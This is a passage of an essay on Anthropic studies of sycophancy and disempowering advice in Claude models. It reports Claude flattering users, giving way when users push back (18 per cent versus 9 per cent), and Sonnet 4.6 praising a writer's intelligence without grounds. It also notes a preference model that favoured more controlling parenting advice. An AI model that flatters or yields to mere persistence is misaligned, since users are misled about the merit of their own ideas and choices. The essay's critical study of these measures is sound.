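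In one of these conversations, a parent has turned off the television, a three-year-old is having a tantrum, and the question is whether to give in and allow ten more minutes. Two answers advise against it for the same reason and suggest nearly the same words to use. The first gives orders, while the second adds that the parent knows the child best. The researchers count only the first as disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher, at 1.25 against 0.56.

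If holding firm is good advice, the parent's approval of either answer is fitting. The first answer may do more to make the parent rely on the AI next time, which is a reasonable concern, but the preference model's choice here should not count as approval of worse advice. The researchers also admit that the model that classified the answers was unreliable and sometimes put identical advice in different categories only because one version included a phrase like "you know best".

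### Reducing flattery

Anthropic's more recent *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a measure that is closer to merit. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model judged whether the answers were sycophantic, partly by whether their praise was in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas. That criterion concerns the strength of an attitude, as does the question of whether someone's delight in a stapler is too strong.

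The model classified Claude as sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when the user had pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when the user had not. Some objections are good ones, but if Claude often gives way simply because a user objects, its agreement is better evidence that the user persisted than that the user's view has merit.

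Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice conversations for training its next models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice conversations caused this, since much else had changed between the two models. The result does show that a newer model doesn't have to flatter users more than its predecessor did.

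An obvious weakness of the measure is that a Claude model decides how much praise an idea deserves. If that model overrates ideas, it will pass answers that are too generous. Anthropic's staff checked some of its verdicts by hand, which helps as long as they judge the ideas better than the model does.

One user asked Claude to praise a piece of writing and then estimate the writer's intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, whereas a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it didn't have enough information to judge. The writer would probably have rated the first answer higher. The writing may have been excellent, in which case some pride in it would be fitting. But if Sonnet would have flattered a dull writer just as warmly, its praise gave this writer no reason to think the writing was excellent.
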